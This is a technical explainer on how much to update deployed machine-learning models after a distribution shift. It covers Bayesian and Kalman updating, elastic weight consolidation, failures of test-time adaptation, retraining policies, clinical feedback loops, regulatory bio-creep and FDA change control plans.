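A team that has confirmed a shift must decide how much to change the model. Changing it too little leaves it wrong, but overcorrecting fits it to chance variation in the latest data. This trade-off is easiest to see when updating a single number, such as an estimated error rate, but it also applies to a network with millions of parameters.

### Weighing new cases against old ones

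Bayesian updating combines new data with a prior, which is what someone believed before seeing them. The strength of a prior can be counted in cases. Suppose two teams both believe that a model's error rate is 5%. One team's prior is worth 100 cases, as if it had already seen 5 errors in 100. The other's is worth 1,000, as if it had seen 50 errors in 1,000. Both then find 3 errors in 10 new cases, and each adds these to its earlier ones:

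(5 + 3) ÷ (100 + 10) = 7.3%

(50 + 3) ÷ (1,000 + 10) = 5.2%

For a prior worth k cases and a sample of n new ones, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + [n ÷ (n + k)] × (error rate in the sample − old estimate)

The team with the weaker prior moves its estimate 9% of the way from 5% to the observed 30%, and the other team moves its estimate 1% of the way. If the prior correctly describes how much error rates vary, the fraction n ÷ (n + k) equals the correlation r that determines regression to the mean, so a team that updates by this fraction has already allowed for the luck in an extreme sample.

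If the true rate is still 5%, the stronger prior gives the better estimate. But if the true rate has jumped to 20%, the team with the weaker prior needs about 200 new cases before its estimate passes 15%, and the team with the stronger prior needs about 2,000. A stronger prior makes the estimate less sensitive to bad luck but also slower to reflect a real change, because the rule gives a sample the same weight in both cases.

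The best guide to k is how much the true rate has varied in the past. A prior worth 100 cases implies that the rate is typically within about 2.2 percentage points of 5%, while a prior worth 1,000 cases implies that it is typically within about 0.7 points.

### The Kalman gain

Each new observation also moves a prior less as data accumulate. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 20% a year after launch, the average of all the weekly rates would take another two years to reach 15%.

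The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, avoids this by assuming that the quantity can change between observations. It updates by

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

K = P ÷ (P + R)

K is the Kalman gain, P is the variance of the error in the current estimate, and R is the variance of the noise in the observation. The table shows how a team that believes the error rate is 5% should respond to observing a rate of 7.5% over one week.

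| Situation | Uncertainty in own estimate | Noise in the weekly figure | Gain | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels a week | 1 point | 1.1 points | 45% | 6.1% |
| 40 labels a week | 1 point | 3.4 points | 8% | 5.2% |
| 400 labels, but more doubt about the 5% | 3 points | 1.1 points | 88% | 7.2% |
| 400 labels, but the team ignores noise | 1 point | 0 points | 100% | 7.5% |

A model should change less when new observations are noisy and more when its current estimate is uncertain. Estimating uncertainty therefore prevents hasty changes only if it includes estimating the noise in the new data. Disagreement within an ensemble, for example, reflects uncertainty in the current estimate more than noise in the data. A system that made larger changes whenever its members disagreed, without also estimating the noise, would change too much whenever a batch was misleading by chance.

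Teams can easily underestimate R, for example by treating clustered failures like Waymo's as independent observations. The step is then too large.

After each observation, P shrinks to (1 − K) × P, and the filter then adds an allowance for drift before the next one. If the team with 400 labels a week allows for a typical drift of 0.2 points a week, the gain settles at about 17%. After a jump from 5% to 20%, the estimate would reach 15% in about six weeks instead of two years. But it would also move more from week to week when nothing has changed.

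### Change-point models

A filter with a settled gain moves the same fraction of the way towards every observation, however surprising it is. A change-point model instead assumes that the rate stays constant for long periods and occasionally jumps. It compares two explanations of each new batch:

odds of a change = earlier odds of a change × (chance of the data if the rate changed ÷ chance of the data if it did not)

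Suppose the team whose 5% prior is worth 1,000 cases allows a 1% chance of a change before each batch, and assumes that after a change any error rate is equally likely. The chance of finding 3 errors in 10 cases is 9.1% if the rate has changed and 1.1% if it hasn't. That result raises the probability of a change only from 1% to 8%. The overall estimate of the error rate, which weights both explanations by their probabilities, is 7.4%.

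Now suppose the team finds 20 errors in 100 cases. That result has a 1% chance if the rate has changed and about a 1 in 2 million chance if it hasn't. The probability of a change rises to over 99%, and the estimate moves to 20.5%. With the same prior but no allowance for a change, the estimate would have moved only to 6.4%. A change-point model's estimate can therefore stay close to the prior when the evidence is weak and still move away from it quickly when the evidence is strong.

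This doesn't remove the trade-off completely. If the team had assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance of a change, the same 20 errors would have raised that probability to only about 65%. A cluster of related errors can also look like a jump. Once the model drops the old prior, its estimate depends on a few recent cases.

### Forgetting and elastic weight consolidation

Retraining a neural network on new data can damage what it learned from old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training changes any parameter that helps reduce the loss on the new data, including parameters that the old task depended on. A developer who still has the old data can prevent it by retraining on a mix of old and new examples. Otherwise, the developer needs some way to limit how far the parameters move.

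Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the new loss:

total loss = loss on new data + (λ ÷ 2) × sum over parameters of Fᵢ × (new value of parameter i − old value)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the old loss rises when parameter i moves away from its old value. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The penalty works like a set of springs, with stiffer springs on the parameters that mattered most to the old task.

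The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the old and new data are independent, then

log p(parameters | all data) = log p(new data | parameters) + log p(parameters | old data) − log p(new data)

What the network learned from the old data becomes the prior for the new data. The exact prior is too complicated to calculate, so the researchers approximate it with a bell curve for each parameter, centred on the old value and narrower where Fᵢ is larger. According to *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025), developers often use this approximation, which ignores interactions between parameters.

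With a single parameter, the connection to the Kalman gain is exact. If H measures how sharply the new loss rises around its own best value, the total loss is lowest at

new value = old value + [H ÷ (H + λF)] × (best value for the new data − old value)

This is the Kalman update with P = 1 ÷ (λF) and R = 1 ÷ H. If H and λ are both 1, a parameter with F = 9 moves 10% of the way to the value that fits the new data, and one with F = 0.1 moves 91% of the way.

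Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all parameters equally protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned the second task well without forgetting the first.

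They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. With ordinary training, the total score across all ten games stayed below 1, while with the penalty the agent learned several games. The agent also used other methods, including a store of recent experience and a few separate parameters for each game.

The method protects old knowledge whether or not it is still correct. This works when a new task leaves the old one unchanged, but under concept shift the penalty would slow the correction of outdated answers. The method may also protect rare cases poorly. F is an average over the old data, so a parameter that matters only to 0.5% of cases can have a low F and change with little penalty.

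### Test-time adaptation and its collapses

Elastic weight consolidation assumes that the new data have labels. Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, usually from unlabelled inputs alone. One such method, Tent, adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. This can help if the network's best guesses are mostly right. But entropy is also zero when the network assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty, so Tent can minimize entropy and still leave the model useless.

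*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies when this happens, using ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of severe damage, such as noise, blur and fog. The table shows average accuracy for three networks that normalise their internal signals differently.

| Network | No adaptation | Tent, images sorted by class | Tent, one image at a time | Tent, all kinds of damage mixed |
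|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6% | 22.0% | 21.5% | 13.4% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 16.5% |

Batch normalisation is vulnerable to changes in the mix of classes because it adjusts each feature using the average of the current batch. Suppose a feature averages 5 for waterbirds and 1 for landbirds. In an evenly mixed batch, subtracting the average of 3 leaves +2 for waterbirds and −2 for landbirds, so the feature separates them. In a batch of only waterbirds, subtracting the average of 5 leaves 0, and the feature no longer identifies them.

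Group and layer normalisation treat each image separately, which avoids this problem but does not prevent the collapse into a single class. With images in class order, the transformer's average accuracy was good, but its accuracy on one kind of noise fell from 6.7% to 1.4%. In the test with mixed damage, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2% when the damage was moderate, but reduced it from 29.9% to 16.5% when the damage was severe and the unadapted model was less accurate.

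A few images produced very large changes to the parameters just before the collapses that Niu and colleagues examined. Their remedy ignores images with high entropy, favours parameter settings where small changes barely affect the loss, and restores the original parameters if average entropy falls suspiciously low. For the transformer with images in class order, accuracy rose from 47.6% with plain entropy reduction to 53.1% with the first step, 54.5% with the first two and 58.2% with all three. The complete method took only about 5% longer than Tent, but it still reduced the group-normalised network's accuracy on images with simulated snow from 40.4% to 23.9%.

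A follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), lists three conditions that earlier methods may depend on: a single kind of shift, inputs that arrive in batches, and classes in equal proportions throughout. None of these is guaranteed in deployment. For example, a wildlife camera may photograph the same herd for an hour, so the classes in that hour are not in equal proportions.

### Using a few labels to decide when to adapt

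A developer who can get a few labels quickly can check whether an adaptation is helping. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a controller, PORTAL, that does this. For each batch, it compares the unchanged model's predictions with those of one or more adapted versions, obtains labels for a few images, and chooses which predictions to use for the rest.

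One experiment used a network trained on photographs and tested on other kinds of picture, such as cartoons and sketches. The adaptation recalculated batch normalisation and averaged the predictions for each image and its mirror image. It worked well when kinds of picture were mixed or came one after another. When the images arrived in blocks of the same class, the results were very different:

- **Always adapting:** 22.58% accuracy
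- **Never adapting:** 50.88%
- **PORTAL:** 51.28%

Almost all of PORTAL's benefit here came from avoiding a harmful adaptation, since it beat the unchanged model by only 0.4 points.

Another experiment shows more clearly that selective use can turn a harmful adaptation into a useful one. Using an alternative model on all 816 batches lowered accuracy by 5.80 points. Accuracy rose by 2.26 points when the controller switched to the alternative only for batches where that model made fewer errors on three labelled images, or by 1.79 points with the labelled images excluded from the score. Labelling randomly chosen images gave a gain of 0.94 points, so much of the benefit came from labelling images on which the two models disagreed strongly.

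A few labels can be enough to choose between versions of a model because each label tests every version on the same image, but it still takes many to separate versions that perform about equally well. In one comparison of two good adaptations, 75 labels still left a 24–39% chance of choosing the worse one.

Choosing whether to use an adaptation can also lose some of its benefit when the adaptation usually helps. On 750,000 damaged ImageNet photographs, always using the adapted predictions gained 1.41 points, while the controller gained 0.59. When three more labels per batch were reserved for making the choice, the controller kept 73% of the available gain.

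PORTAL groups images by what the competing versions predict and assumes that labelled and unlabelled images in each group have the same mix of true classes. To reuse old labels, it must also assume that this mix stays the same over time. Zhang and colleagues tested a concept shift, in which the mix suddenly reverses while the predictions stay the same. A controller that kept all its old evidence requested no new labels and kept its old choice, and accuracy fell from 72.21% to 22.54%. Multiplying the old counts by 0.9 at each step raised accuracy to 67.66%. This discount limits the total weight of past evidence to about ten batches, so it has much the same effect as the drift allowance in a Kalman filter.

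Labels also have to arrive before the system uses its predictions for the rest of the batch, which rules out slow outcomes such as loan repayment.

The labels were more useful for training than for choosing between existing versions. When the researchers also used them to train a new classifier for later batches, accuracy on the pictures rose to 72.64%, from 59.68% with the best fixed adaptation. Each run used 393 labels. But keeping a change that helped on one batch could hurt on the next. In a test that either kept or undid each update, keeping it gained 0.23 points immediately and lost 0.20 on the following batch.

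### Spending a limited budget on updates

Adaptation is only one possible response to a shift. Two papers from spring 2026 compare it with cheaper and more expensive responses and assign a cost to each.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that chooses among seven actions. Recalibration costs 0.2 units, a rollback to an earlier model 1.5 and full retraining 12. The system labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper confidence bound on the current error rate. If the bound is at most 20%, the system can use only low-cost actions; if it is higher, the system passes cases to people and schedules a rollback or retraining.

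The table shows results on tissue images from a sequence of hospitals. Violations are breaches of the 20% limit, and recovery time is in simulation steps.

| Policy | Cost | Violations | Recovery time | Lowest accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 71% |
| Constant test-time adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 79% |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 77% |
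| Controller without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 78% |
| Controller with the error bound | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 81% |

The error bound seems worth the extra resources it requires, since adding it removed the violations and shortened recovery. But the results are less conclusive than they look because the comparison gives no margins of error. It also leaves out the answer rate, so passing more cases to people could explain some of the improvement.

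*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares ways of updating a model that predicts loan default, using 1.35 million real loans. Rahman and Tabassum trained the model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018. Retraining cost 5 units and recalibration cost 1. They measured volatility as the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error.

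| Policy | Cost | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.608 | 3.5% | 0.032 |
| Recalibration every year | 9 | 0.608 | 2.6% | 0.042 |
| Retraining every year | 45 | 0.661 | 2.5% | 0.031 |
| Selective updates | 12 | 0.641 | 3.2% | 0.029 |

The selective policy retrained once and recalibrated twice. It kept 62% of the AUROC improvement from yearly retraining at 27% of the cost. Yearly recalibration improved average calibration but made performance less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that it overreacted to short-term noise, which would mean that each correction was too large. But with about 150,000 loans a year on average, random noise should usually have been small. Real swings in the default rate, which the correction followed a year late, may explain more of the volatility.

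The evidence that selective updating is steadier is weak. The confidence interval for its volatility is 0.026 to 0.069, compared with 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. Rahman and Tabassum also chose its thresholds from 23 distinct options using the same nine years of data, so selective updating would probably look worse over the next nine because of regression to the mean. Low volatility is also a doubtful goal by itself, because a model that is equally bad every year has no volatility.

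The timing of the labels probably favoured frequent updates. For 2015, yearly retraining used loans issued from 2012 to 2014, but at the start of 2015 a real lender wouldn't yet know which of the newest loans would default.

The two systems also differ in the shifts they can handle. The loan policy does nothing unless the inputs have changed enough, even if the model's measured accuracy has fallen. It would therefore not respond to a pure concept shift, whereas the error bound used by Lamaakal and colleagues would.

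Other studies disagree about how much frequent retraining helps. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency visits and found an average AUROC of 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found a calibration error of 3.1% with weekly retraining and 5.2% without retraining. Even if frequent retraining barely improves the ranking of patients, it may be worthwhile for a hospital that needs accurate probabilities, for instance to forecast demand for beds.

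### Models that change the outcomes they learn from

All of these methods use new outcomes as evidence about the world, but a model in use can alter those outcomes. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of readings would die without extra treatment. A model flags them, doctors give them the extra treatment, and only 20 die. The records now show a 20% risk for that pattern. If the hospital retrains the model on these records and flags only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it will stop flagging this group, and the death rate may return to 40%.

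Monitoring the error rate could even trigger the harmful retraining, because every flagged patient whom the doctors save looks like a false alarm. The model therefore appears to get worse as its warnings help doctors save more patients.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) simulated this problem with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers varied how often doctors acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining.

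One model can also spoil the data for another. A mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when researchers built it after a kidney-injury model was in use. When both were in use together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These ranges are wide because hospitals rarely know in advance how doctors will respond or how well the treatment will work. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every scenario.

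Hospitals could at least record which patients a prediction affected, as Vaid, one of the researchers, recommends in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* If the records include both the prediction and any treatment that followed, analysts can try to separate low-risk patients from those whom treatment saved. This is still difficult, because doctors choose whom to treat partly for reasons the records omit.

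The same issue affects SPARRA, a score used in Scotland to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that family doctors can already see the scores from version 3 and may act on them. Some of the outcomes available for training and checking version 4 could therefore reflect admissions that doctors prevented by acting on those scores.

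### Decline through a series of approved updates

A model can also get worse through updates that each pass a reasonable test. Regulators often use non-inferiority tests, which accept a new product if it is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. If each version only has to be nearly as good as the one before, small losses can add up, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in simulated updates to a diagnostic model. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one of them improved. In one simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Starting from 90% on both, the true values would be:

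| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the previous version? | Acceptable compared with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% | Yes | No |
| Update 8 | 85% | 85% | Yes | No |

When the researchers tested each version only against the last approved one, performance consistently declined. The decline could happen without bad intentions, for example if a company repeatedly simplified its model or overfitted it to the training data.

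Comparing every version with the original would stop this decline, but it would let a much-improved model fall back to where it started. In a second simulation, where proposed versions got better for a while and then alternated between improving and declining, that policy did almost as badly as approving every version.

Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each new version with all previously approved ones. Their method also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period, because repeated tests will eventually approve a bad update by chance. The stricter policies controlled the decline in the first simulation. In the second, testing against only the last approved version gave the best average performance, because good updates passed its less demanding tests more easily.

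These error limits assume that the patient population stays constant, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. That is a serious restriction because distribution shift is a common reason for updating a model. If the ranking of model versions keeps changing, an update that looks bad this month may be the best one next month, so it is hard even to define a bad approval.

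### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA traditionally approved medical AI as a fixed product, and companies needed a new review for later changes. With a predetermined change control plan, a company can get certain changes authorised when the FDA reviews the device, then make them without another submission. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and release them, and what effects they might have.

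*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan gives no general permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any AI device that adapts during use, according to Healthcare Dive.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial change normally requires a new assessment, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it in the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* says the law does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

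Few American manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol for making them, an assessment of their impact and a way of notifying users.

Whether a plan prevents bio-creep depends on which comparisons it requires. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, which limits how far overall performance can fall over many updates. For subgroups of patients, however, the new version had to be non-inferior to the previous one. If every update follows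 that rule, a small subgroup could lose a little accuracy each time without noticeably affecting the overall figures. Comparing the subgroup's results with those from every earlier approved version would reveal the decline, if the subgroup had enough labelled cases.
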